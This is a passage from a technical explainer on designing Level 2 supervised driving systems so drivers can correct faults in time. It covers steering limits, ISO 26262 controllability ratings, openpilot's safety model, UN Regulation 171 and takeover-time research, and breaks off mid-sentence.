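# Designing driver-assistance automation that a supervising driver can correct in time

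## What a supervised driving system does and what it leaves to the driver

A supervised driving system continuously steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and the system, and corrects the system when it goes wrong. The driver remains responsible throughout. These systems are Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by the standards body SAE International, and are known in UN vehicle rules as Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS). About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had one, up from less than 1% in 2015, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

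On a motorway at 110 km/h, a supervised driving system might stop following a worn lane line and start following a mark left over from roadworks, which runs towards the next lane at an angle of one degree. The dashboard would show no warning. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, give this kind of error as one way automated steering might fail on a real road.

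At that speed and angle the car moves sideways at about half a metre per second. A 1.9 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of clearance on each side, so a tyre will reach the line after 1.5 seconds. Suppose the drift becomes perceptible after 0.4 seconds, when the car is about 20 cm off course. The driver, who is attentive and has both hands on the wheel, starts to steer back 0.8 seconds later, when 16 cm of clearance remain. A firm correction takes just over a quarter of a second to cancel the sideways motion and uses another 7 cm, so the tyre stops about 9 cm short of the line, which it would have crossed if the driver had taken 0.2 seconds longer to respond.

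### Who does what

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, divides driving into subtasks that include steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed on a sustained basis, but detects and responds to only some of what happens on the road. The driver does the rest and supervises the system. J3016 defines supervising to include responding to inappropriate actions by the system, so correcting it is part of the driver's ordinary job. In one of its examples, a faulty brake caliper pulls a Level 2 car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. The driver notices the car leaving its lane and either steers it back or switches the feature off. The driver must also be ready to take over all of the driving immediately, and the system must release control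 immediately on request.

According to a plain-language chart of the SAE levels in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), people are driving whenever a Level 2 feature is on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets the conditions for approving cars with driver control assistance systems (DCAS), classes these systems as Level 2 and states that no responsibility passes from the driver to the system. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement a paradox because drivers are expected to pay constant attention while having a smaller part in controlling the car.

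A level describes how the manufacturer has divided the roles between driver and system, not how well the system drives. A system that drives for weeks without an error is still Level 2 if its design depends on the driver to catch errors. This distinction matters more as the systems take on more of the journey. According to the IEA, hands-free versions, often sold as "Level 2+", were on 10% of the cars sold in China in 2025 and 6% of those sold in the United States. *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%* (Tang, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, quotes a Chinese industry ministry official who put Level 2 at 70.5% of passenger cars in China for the year to July, and assistance that follows a navigation route at 34.2%.

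At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching until the system asks them to take over. J3016 requires only that this person be receptive, as someone can hear a telephone ring without watching it. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after its request. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, gave drivers 10 seconds. A Level 2 system does not have to give the driver this time. Level 3 cars remain rare, and Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from a model update in early 2026 in favour of a Level 2+ system usable in more places.

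### From the first sign to the correction

An intervention has five steps: the driver perceives a change, recognises it as wrong, decides what to do and acts, and then the car responds. Accident investigators use a similar breakdown to judge whether a driver could have avoided a crash. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 2023) adapted that breakdown to Level 2 in a driving simulator.

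Automation changes several of the steps. A driver steering by hand knows where the car is meant to go, but a supervising driver has to compare the path the car is taking with the path it should take, and a small deviation may look like ordinary wandering within the lane. When the system in the simulator ran wide in a bend, the drivers reported that they felt a need to step in only as the car came close to the centre line or began to cross it. Acting can also take longer, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first bring them back. Paula and colleagues call this delay hands-on time.

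The decision is easy when the car drifts, because any driver would turn the wheel back, but it is harder when the remedy is unfamiliar. In the study's second scenario, the car's automatic emergency braking, a separate safety function, braked unnecessarily while the Level 2 system was driving and a lorry was following. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although half of the group had received written information about the system, based on real car manuals.

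Response time covers the steps up to the start of the driver's corrective action, counted from the first perceptible sign of the fault. After it comes the recovery, the time the car needs to return to a safe path. Available time runs from the start of the fault to the last moment at which a correction can still prevent harm, and by that moment the correction must have taken effect. The basic condition is therefore:

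response time + recovery time ≤ available time

The available time also has to cover any interval after the fault begins but before anyone could perceive it. On the motorway, that interval was 0.4 seconds, the response took 0.8 seconds and the recovery took just under 0.3, so together they barely fit into the 1.5 seconds before the tyre would reach the line. This calculation is slightly cautious, because a car that is already turning back approaches the line more slowly than one left to drift.

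The time a driver has to correct the car also depends on which harm the designer wants to prevent. If another car of the same width is level with the drifting one, in the middle of the next lane, the two will touch after about 3 seconds. A driver who is too slow to stay in the lane may still be quick enough to avoid the collision. On a two-way road, where the next lane carries oncoming traffic, the timing is different. In the simulated bend, the oncoming car was 2.75 seconds from impact when the test car crossed the centre line.

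Mole and colleagues built their simulator experiment around this kind of time budget. They described each steering fault by how long the car would take to leave the lane if the driver did nothing, then subtracted the driver's reaction time to get the margin left at takeover. If a fault would carry the car out of its lane in 4.7 seconds and the driver reacts after 2 seconds, the margin is 2.7 seconds. A gentler fault gives the driver more time, but some of it is lost because people respond more slowly to a slower drift.

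Good driver monitoring may shorten the driver's response, and gentler steering gives the driver more time to respond. In *Safety*, a page of the documentation for its adaptive cruise control and lane-centring software, openpilot, comma.ai states two design aims: the driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The page adds that an alert driver is necessary but not sufficient for safety. UN Regulation 171 requires much the same. Whatever the system does, including when it fails, must remain controllable given the driver's likely reaction time. Safety engineers classify hazards by controllability, which is the probability that harm can be avoided, chiefly by the driver, once a hazardous condition has arisen.

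### Sideways acceleration and jerk

The time a driver has to correct a steering fault depends largely on how hard and how suddenly the system can push the car sideways. Lateral acceleration, which people feel as a push against the door in a bend, grows with the square of the speed and with the tightness of the curve. At 3 m/s², a little under a third of gravity, a 70 kg driver feels a sideways force equal to the weight of about 21 kg. Most people would call that a brisk bend. On a curve with a radius of 190 m, a car reaches 3 m/s² at about 86 km/h and about 4.1 m/s² at 100 km/h.

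Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers standing in a train notice it when the driver brakes. They can lean against a steady deceleration, but stumble if it starts or stops suddenly. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes 0.6 seconds to build up.

Lateral acceleration and jerk affect safety as well as comfort. For lane keeping in passenger cars, UNECE sets 3 m/s² as the highest lateral acceleration a manufacturer may specify, and it limits the jerk the system generates to 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. If a car on a straight road reached 3 m/s² instantly, it would move 1.5 m sideways in the first second. If the acceleration built up at 5 m/s³, the car would move just under 0.8 m, and 0.8 m is all the clearance the car on the motorway has. The company comma.ai, starting from two ISO standards, estimates that a car at maximum steering would take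 0.9 seconds to move a full metre sideways, which makes the one-degree drift a mild fault by comparison.

### Wrong actions, omissions and silence

An automation fault is any action or omission by the system that would cause harm if the driver did nothing. The cause may be a broken part or a wrong judgement. J3016 reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions and excludes temporary lapses caused by the limits of a Level 1 or 2 design. That distinction helps an engineer find the cause, but if the car drifts, the driver has the same time to correct it in either case.

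In a wrong action, the system does something it should not, such as following a stray line or braking for an obstacle that is not there. George and colleagues staged one in a simulator. While overtaking, the car steered across the path of a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle, and only the driver could prevent the crash. A failed detection is itself an omission, so one fault can include both an omission and a wrong action. In a plain omission, the system fails to do something it should, such as braking for a stopped vehicle or turning far enough in a curve. The driver then has no sudden movement to react to and must notice that the car has not braked or turned enough.

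The bend that Paula and colleagues simulated was of this second kind. They had first driven two production systems, from Volkswagen and Tesla, on a winding country road and found that the cars could run wide in tight curves because their lateral acceleration was capped at 3 m/s². The cap protects the driver against violent steering, but here it caused an omission. In the simulator, all 31 drivers who had left the system on entered the oncoming lane.

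Whether the driver gets a warning matters at least as much as what the fault is. In a silent failure, the driver gets none. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reviews an experiment in which automation switched off without warning and 75% of the participants could not keep the car in its lane. A silent failure is harder for the designer to deal with when the system keeps running with a false picture of the road. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes how this happens at Level 2, when the system's perception or plan does not match the actual hazard and it therefore issues no takeover request. A warning that depends on the same false picture cannot be relied on to reveal the error.

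Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, examined about 11 hours of real driving in 13 models now on sale from three manufacturers. They studied lane keeping assist, a narrower function than a full Level 2 system, and asked whether the dashboard display showed when the camera could no longer detect the lane markings. No record exists of what each car's camera could detect from second to second, so they estimated it statistically from the display, the driver's steering and the confidence of an independent camera system. By that estimate, the display reported the lane as "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. This figure is approximate because the method assumes that the three signals err independently. When the display showed a detected lane but the independent system had low confidence and the driver was not in control,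 the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the display and the independent system agreed.

Announcing a fault helps the driver only if the warning comes early enough. In road tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) found that two cars issued their takeover requests on average about half a second before leaving the lane. In Paula and colleagues' simulator, the warning came 0.35 seconds after the car had crossed the line, which was still sooner than in the production cars the simulator was modeled on. Faults like these count as announced, but the driver has to catch them without the warning's help.

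UN Regulation 171 requires a system to detect failures that affect its safe operation and to inform the driver of them. If the system cannot detect one of its declared limits, the manufacturer must document this and justify to the approval authority why it does not affect safe operation.

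## Writing safety goals that depend on a human supervisor

A safety goal is a top-level requirement that engineers derive from a hazard, such as "prevent steering that takes the car out of its lane". For a supervised driving system, engineers also have to decide how much they can rely on the driver to avoid harm. They typically do this with the standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which applies to electrical and electronic systems in series production vehicles.

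### From a hazard to an integrity level

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by a malfunction, and a hazardous event as that hazard in a particular driving situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that these definitions assume a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. Yet a lane-centring system that follows a leftover road marking may be working exactly as designed. Its error then falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers functions that work correctly but are inadequate (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The first version of ISO 21448 proposed the same risk ratings as ISO 26262 (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, 2020), so both kinds of automation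 fault are rated using the same estimate of what the driver can do.

Analysts give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often cars are in the driving situation, whatever the chance of the malfunction itself. Controllability has four classes:

- C0: controllable in general
- C1: simply controllable
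- C2: normally controllable
- C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable

Shinde and colleagues point out that the classes assume an attentive driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the reference driver as an average driver in suitable condition with standard driver training.

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how much mitigation the hazard requires. ASIL D is the most demanding and A the least, while QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. For classes from 1 upwards, the level depends on the sum of the three numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. An analyst who rates a serious event C1 instead of C3 lowers its level from D to B, a reduction justified only by the driver's expected response.

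According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), engineers then write a safety goal for every hazardous event rated above QM and derive all later safety requirements from these goals.

### Unintended steering, worked through

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) carried out this analysis on a generic system for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. They considered how each of 24 functions could go wrong, using prompts such as "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". For the function that calculates the steering needed to return to the path, these two prompts give too much steering and steering to the wrong side. They found 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard for the whole car. Their final list has five hazards: too little steering, too much steering, unexpected loss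 of the system, a badly coordinated handover between driver and system, and interference with other systems such as stability control.

Take too much steering on a divided highway, at a speed between 100 and 130 km/h, while the driver is making no manoeuvre. The car leaves its path and hits a rigid object beside the road. Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this kind of situation, so exposure is E4. The crash could kill, so severity is S3. The analysts judged the event difficult or impossible to control, which is C3. The sum is 10 and the level is D. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) gives ratings for the same road at other speeds, and for too little steering:

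| Speed | Too much steering | Too little steering |
|---|---|---|
| Above 130 km/h | E3, S3, C3: ASIL C | E3, S3, C1: ASIL A |
| 100–130 km/h | E4, S3, C3: ASIL D | E4, S3, C1: ASIL B |
| 40–100 km/h | E4, S3, C3: ASIL D | E4, S3, C1: ASIL B |
| Up to 40 km/h | E4, S1, C1: QM | E4, S1, C1: QM |

These ratings are for a Level 1 system, which steers while the driver controls the speed. Becker and colleagues reached the same overall levels, D and B, for a Level 2 system with an engaged driver. Situations above 130 km/h get a lower rating because driving that fast is less common. Analysts give each hazard the highest level they find in any situation, so too much steering is ASIL D.

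An attentive driver does not lower that rating, because the analysts assumed no limit on how hard the system could steer. Their requirements do limit the system's steering authority, which must be low enough not to interfere significantly with a driver who is taking over. If the software calculates a steering command above the limit, the system must move to a safe state and notify the driver. Engineers must also confirm, for each permitted use, that the driver has enough time to resume steering after a failure, and must confirm this separately for a silent failure. The study lists both the cap on lateral acceleration and the time allowed for releasing control as "to be determined".

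Too little steering gets a controllability rating of C1, presumably because a driver who is already watching only has to steer. If the driver is already making a manoeuvre when the steering falls short, the rating drops to C0. A simulation by Paula and colleagues casts doubt on the C1 rating, because every driver who had left the system on in the simulated bend entered the oncoming lane. One bend cannot settle the rating for every road, but the C1 rating isn't backed by an experiment of its own. Monkhouse and colleagues write that analysts usually arrive at such ratings at a desk, through large spreadsheets of assumptions and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability".

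Becker and colleagues rated Level 2 twice, because reports of misuse suggested that drivers could not always resume control immediately. Four of the five safety goals are ASIL B if the design ensures that the driver stays engaged, but all five are ASIL D if it leaves room for foreseeable misuse. With an engaged driver, the system can be fail-passive, which means that when it fails, it stops acting and immediately leaves the steering to the driver. With a disengaged driver, it has to give notice first and keep working in the meantime.

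A manufacturer that claims the lower levels therefore has to treat driver monitoring as a safety function. NHTSA's list of hazardous malfunctions includes a monitor that checks the driver too rarely and one that keeps reporting the same state of attention whatever the driver does.

### The driver as part of the control loop

Becker and colleagues also used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STPA represents the car as a set of control loops, in which controllers receive feedback and issue control actions. A hazard arises when a controller issues an unsafe action or fails to issue one needed for safety. The driver and the lane-centring computer are both controllers, so analysts examine their actions in the same way.

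Analysts start from the loss they want to prevent, here a crash, and list each controller's actions and the circumstances in which it might take them. For each combination, they consider whether a hazard could follow if the controller failed to act, acted when it should not, or acted too early, too late, too strongly or too weakly. They then look for the causes of each hazardous case.

The lane-centring computer can adjust the steering, engage and disengage. The driver can switch the system on, switch it off and resume steering. Becker and colleagues found 48 unsafe control actions, 21 of them the driver's. They identified 1,005 possible causes, of which 55 could affect the driver's resumption of steering.

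STPA also identified a hazard that the function-by-function review had not listed separately, in which neither the driver nor the system is steering. The study assumed that a Level 2 system switches itself off as a precaution when it detects an inattentive driver, as systems on sale at the time did. This can leave the steering to someone who is not ready to take over, even though every component has worked as designed.

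Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen used STPA to divide the work between driver and system. Tellis's *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* presents the principles they developed together. At Level 2, the driver's duties are much the same as in J3016, and the only item listed for the automation is controllability. If debris falls from a lorry in front of a car using a Level 2 traffic-jam system, the driver has to recognise it, not the system. But the system has to behave predictably, give priority to the driver's inputs and avoid encouraging the driver to stop watching.

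### openpilot and the option of doing nothing

The design of openpilot follows a similar division. comma.ai derived the two requirements on its *Safety* page from a hazard and risk analysis and a study of failure modes. The driver must be able to retake control at once by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must never change its path too quickly for the driver to react. These requirements correspond to two of Becker and colleagues' five goals, those on handover and excessive steering. Neither requirement obliges the car to steer enough or to keep steering.

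An older comma.ai post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains the reasoning. It lists three principles, of which the first is that the driver must always be paying attention and the other two are the same two requirements.

The post adds that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". Drivers must never rely on the car to take or maintain an action. They can rely on it only not to do things such as jerk the wheel or keep acting after they press the brake.

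Doing nothing is safe if the driver has time to take over, but a bend may not leave enough time. Becker and colleagues rated both insufficient steering and unexpected loss of the system ASIL B, even with an engaged driver. These ratings do not support the claim that doing nothing is always safe, because an event that was always safe would need no safety goal.

The claim is still useful in practice because, if the system may stop acting at any moment, a simple device can enforce the two requirements by blocking commands. In openpilot this device is the panda, an interface between the car and the computer that runs openpilot's neural network. The panda keeps a variable that records whether openpilot may control the car. Turning on cruise control sets the variable, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it. The panda blocks all control messages to the car while the variable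 is clear and restricts how openpilot can use them while it is set. The car's built-in limits on driver-assistance commands provide further protection.

The panda does all of this without information about where the lane is. If the neural network mistakes a shadow for a lane line and commands a violent left turn, the panda blocks the command because it exceeds a limit, just as it would if the lane really did turn left. Engineers can test a few fixed limits thoroughly, but they cannot test a neural network on every scene it might encounter. The post concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and it invites users to modify the network as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. The company now threatens to ban from its servers any modified version that disables driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation, along with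 that version's users.

However, a wrong command that stays within the limits still reaches the steering, and the driver would have to catch it. The one-degree drift on the motorway is one example. The first principle, attention, depends on monitoring software separate from the panda code, and ultimately on the driver.

### Controllability as a condition of approval

UN Regulation 171 makes controllability a condition of approval. Paragraph 5.3.4 requires a control strategy that reduces the risk of collisions while remaining controllable, so a manufacturer cannot reduce controllability to prevent more collisions. Paragraph 5.3.6 requires the system's actions to stay controllable given the driver's likely reaction time. This applies to all control actions, including those that result from reaching the system's limits or from switching off. The driver must be able to intervene safely at any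 time, even partway through a manoeuvre. UNECE lists ways to achieve this, including limiting the steering output, adjusting the car's position in the lane and monitoring the driver.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a hazard that is hard to control can still get a low rating if the driving situation is rare. Paragraph 5.3.6 also covers actions the system takes without malfunctioning, and it makes no allowance for rare situations. However, it is difficult to test directly. Its wording, "shall be designed to", is what UNECE uses for requirements that assessors can check more easily by analysing the design than by measuring performance.

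### Why driving better is not enough

The reasoning behind these goals can be set out in five steps:

1. The driver is the safeguard against automation faults. Actuator limits and emergency braking catch some of them, but the driver has to catch the rest.
2. To correct a fault, the driver needs time to respond, authority over the car, information about what it is doing, and attention.
3. If any of these is missing altogether, the safeguard fails.
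4. The system cannot reliably tell when it is wrong, so it cannot save behaviour that removes the safeguard for the occasions when it is right.
5. A Level 2 system should therefore never behave in a way that removes time, authority, information or attention, even if it would usually drive better by doing so.

The third step allows some trade-offs among the four. A slower drift can make up for a brief lapse of attention because it gives the driver more time to look back. But extra time does not help a driver who is asleep, and even an attentive driver cannot correct the car without being able to overpower the steering.

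The last step is the easiest to dispute, because a system that drives better might do less harm overall even with a weaker safeguard. Let *f* be the number of faults per million kilometres and *c* the share that drivers correct in time. The number of faults that cause harm is then:

harmful faults = *f* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a gentle system makes 10 faults per million kilometres and drivers correct 99% of them, leaving 0.1 uncorrected. A sharper system makes half as many faults, but so abruptly that drivers correct only 50%. That leaves 2.5 uncorrected, 25 times as many. To match the gentle system, the sharper one could make only 0.2 faults per million kilometres, one-fiftieth of the gentle system's rate.

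The objection is stronger if drivers are poor at catching faults. If they corrected only 20% of the gentle system's faults and none of the sharper one's, the sharper system would do less harm once it cut faults by more than 20%. But then the manufacturer could no longer justify a rating of C1. It would have to meet the more demanding goals for a disengaged driver, and could not cite the driver's supervision to defend the sharper steering. Improving the system may also lower *c*, since UNECE warns that drivers tend to trust a better system more and supervise it less.

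### A swerve too fast to check

An evasive swerve is a hard case for this argument. Suppose a wheel comes off a lorry ahead, the car cannot stop in time, and the next lane appears to be free. To move 2 m sideways in one second, the car needs a steady lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², which is above the cap for lane keeping. If its tyre starts 0.8 m from the line, it reaches the line after about 0.6 seconds. By the time a driver who takes 0.8 seconds to respond touches the wheel, the car has moved 1.3 m, and only the system has checked the next lane.

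Swerving prevents a serious crash if the system is right, but may cause one if it has mistaken a shadow for a wheel. The driver has no time to correct the swerve, so by the five steps above, a Level 2 system should not attempt it.

The case for an exemption is that if a collision will happen before the driver can respond, the swerve does not take away a working safeguard. This holds only when the danger is real. In a false alarm, the swerve is itself the error, and the driver has no time to correct it. The exemption is therefore justified only if the function rarely acts by mistake.

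Emergencies are rare, but that does not lower the rating, because exposure in ISO 26262 is based on the driving situation, and a mistaken swerve could happen on any stretch of motorway. Such a swerve would be rated E4, S3 and C3, which is ASIL D. A strict cap on steering would not solve the problem, because it would also prevent the swerve when it was needed. The perception that triggers the manoeuvre therefore has to be trustworthy in its own right, and comma.ai's safety model avoids this dependence on perception.

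UN Regulation 171 allows emergency functions, but mainly for braking. A car with a supervised driving system must also have automatic emergency braking, which the driving system may not suppress while active. Under paragraph 5.3.6, the car's deceleration must remain manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic unless safety requires harder braking, but the paragraph has no matching exception for steering. A mistaken swerve can put the car in the path of oncoming traffic, whereas hard braking keeps it in its lane. Mistaken braking can still be dangerous when a lorry is following, and most drivers in Paula and colleagues' simulator failed to override it.

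An emergency swerve is easier to justify as a separate function with its own safety goals. It should act only when braking cannot prevent the collision and the sensors confirm that the space beside the car is clear, and it should yield if the driver steers against it. The manufacturer would need to show that false activations are acceptably rare without relying on the driver to correct any of them. The system that steers the rest of the time should stay within its ordinary limits, even when its software calculates with high confidence that a sharper move would be better.

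## Estimating how long drivers need to notice and respond

If a safety goal relies on the driver, the designer needs to estimate how quickly the driver will respond. No single estimate suits every fault, and average times in published experiments range from less than 1 second to almost 20. The designer should start with experiments on silent failures, because the driver has to notice those without a warning. The experiment should match the fault in whether it affects steering or braking and whether it is sudden or gradual, and drivers' hands should be where the system allows them to be. The designer should then choose a response time that nearly all drivers can meet, based on the results, and add an allowance for whatever made the experiment easier than ordinary driving.

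### Where the clock starts

Most studies measure takeover time, which runs from a takeover request or a critical event on the road to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers commonly define that input as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through 10% of its travel.

When automation fails silently, no alert marks the point from which to measure the driver's response time. The experimenter knows when the fault began, but the driver may see nothing at first. A response time measured from the start of the fault includes any interval before the fault was perceptible. A designer who uses that figure should not add the interval again.

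Glances away from the road make response time harder to measure. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, examined 286 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes in the United States. In one version of their analysis, they timed the driver's response from a first visual cue, set at 10 seconds before the collision. If the driver was looking elsewhere at that moment, they timed it from when the driver's eyes returned to the road. This suits a study of how people react to what they see, but a designer must also count the rest of the glance, because the car keeps moving during it.

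Response time also depends on where the driver's hands are. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) describes a takeover as several processes that run in parallel: the driver looks back at the road, moves hands and feet to the controls and works out what to do. The slowest of these determines how long the takeover takes. After a takeover request, drivers can move their hands to the wheel while still assessing the situation. In a silent failure, nothing prompts them to do so until they have recognised the fault, so having their hands off the wheel probably adds the full movement time to their response.

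*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest meta-analysis of takeover times, excluded studies that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. In the silent-failure experiment by Mole and colleagues, participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel. The difference between the two results would not show how much time hands-off driving adds to a driver's response, because the studies also differ in roads, warnings and faults. The maker of a hands-free system needs to measure that added time in its own car.

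### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between experimental conditions rather than between drivers, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how long a slow driver takes to respond.

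They analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment that differed in only one way. Second, they looked for correlations across all the studies between the average time and 18 features, such as the participants' age or the type of warning. Third, they combined both kinds of evidence in a statistical model that estimated each feature's effect while holding the others constant and allowing for unexplained differences between studies.

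The results for takeover requests show why the analysis needed more than one method. In experiments that tested responses both with and without a request, the request shortened response time by 0.58 seconds. Across all the studies, however, drivers took an average of 2.75 seconds to respond with a request and 2.40 seconds without one, probably because studies of Level 3 and above usually included a request and more often gave drivers something else to do.

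Urgency strongly affected how long drivers took to respond, whichever method was used. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or when the experimenter had told them to react as fast as possible. They took 3.95 seconds when a collision was at least 15 seconds away or when none was foreseeable.

In the paired comparisons, holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. The difference fits the account of parallel processes, because a driver holding a phone has to put it down before steering.

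Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in takeover time between younger and older drivers across six experiments, which compared groups with average ages as far apart as 23 and 67. Studies with older participants did report slightly longer times, but they also differed in other respects, such as the type of simulator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time partly reflects when drivers choose to act, and that cautious older drivers may act early. If so, older drivers may still be slower than younger ones when they have no time to spare.

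The statistical model also gives rough figures for Level 2. Its equation gives an average of 1.8 seconds for a driver with no visual task, no audible or vibrating request, no other traffic to consider and at most 8 seconds before a collision. The average rises to 2.2 seconds if the driver has to take other road users into account. Only 62 of the 520 conditions were at Level 2 and only 34 had no request, so these figures depend heavily on data from other kinds of driving.

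### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

The time budget is the time between a takeover request or event and the collision or other limit. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, respectively. The drivers with 7 seconds may have been just as able to act quickly, since people with time to spare use some of it to check their mirrors or settle into a better driving position.

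In their 2019 review, McDonald and colleagues estimated that takeover time rises by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of time budget, over budgets from 3 to 30 seconds. Drivers' responses in manual emergencies slow by a similar amount, 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The relationship is not always so regular. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists a 2024 experiment in which average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 with 15. In another experiment it lists, drivers took almost the same time with a 4-second budget as with a 7-second one.

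Average takeover time therefore depends partly on the time budget the experiment sets, and a designer who reads it as a requirement can go wrong. The 3.04 seconds measured with a 7-second budget overstates how long drivers need when they hurry. The 1.14 seconds measured with a 3-second budget does not prove that 1.2 seconds is enough, because hurried drivers tend to brake and steer more harshly, and some crash. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger.

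The designer should instead start with a proposed available time, then check how long drivers took to respond in experiments that gave them about that much time, and whether they had enough time left to recover. If they didn't, the fault has to develop more slowly, and the designer needs to look up the response time for the new available time. Slowing the fault still helps because response time rises by only 0.27 seconds for each extra second available, which leaves drivers almost three-quarters of the added time to recover.

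### Silent steering failures

When steering fails silently, drivers use much more of the extra time. Mole and colleagues asked 20 people aged 20 to 32 to supervise automated steering in a simulator. The car drove round a bend at about 29 km/h on a road 3 m wide. In each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift towards one edge. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel, close enough to reach without letting go of the wheel.

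The researchers tested 28 different failures. In the most severe, the car stopped turning and went straight, and the driver had 2.2 seconds before it left the road. In the mildest of the four failures they repeated most often, the steering was wrong by only 0.3 degrees per second, and the driver had 9.6 seconds.

They fitted a straight line to the results. If *F* is the time in seconds before the car would leave the road:

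average margin left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × *F*

The average response time is whatever remains of *F*. For the four repeated failures, the line gives these values:

| Time before leaving the road | Average response time | Average margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

For every extra second that a gentler failure gave drivers before the car reached the edge, they took 0.64 seconds longer to respond and kept 0.36 seconds as extra margin. They would have kept the whole second if they had a fixed reaction time, and none of it if they always waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the error they see over time, so a small error has to persist for longer before they act.

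Before applying these figures, a designer has to check how the experimenters defined leaving the road. Mole and colleagues treated the car as a single point, so they counted it as leaving its lane when its centre crossed the lane marking. In the one-degree motorway drift described earlier, the tyre would reach the marking after 1.5 seconds and the centre would cross it after 3.3. The fitted line gives an average response time of about 1.8 seconds for a failure of that severity. The average participant would therefore have let the car start to enter the next lane, but the experiment would have counted the response as safe. The comparison is only approximate, because the simulated car was much slower and was in a bend.

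The experiment also tested a distraction that let drivers keep their eyes on the road. In half of the trials, drivers listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button when they heard one of two targets and kept count of both. This task reduced the average margin by only 0.1 seconds. It also made the drivers' first steering correction about 12% weaker for the same margin, and it probably made their timing more variable.

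Almost every driver stayed on the road, so Mole and colleagues used the fitted model to predict how often a wider population would fail. They counted a takeover as too late if it left less than half a second. For a failure that gave the driver 2 seconds, the listening task more than tripled the predicted share of late takeovers, from 1.3% to 4.4%, even though it barely delayed the average takeover.

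### Looming and the vehicle ahead

When a supervised driving system fails to brake, the driver's main cue is looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets nearer, because there is no sideways drift to notice. This growth is hard to see at first. A stopped car 1.8 m wide fills about 0.7 degrees of the driver's view at 150 m and 1.7 degrees at 60 m. At 108 km/h, the driver covers the distance between those points in 3 seconds, and the image is growing about six times as fast at the end of that time as at the start.

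Dividing the size of the image by its rate of growth gives an estimate of the time to collision, without any need to know the distance or the speed. Models of braking commonly use the inverse, so that the looming signal rises as the collision approaches. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, describe a driver who accumulates this signal until it reaches a threshold:

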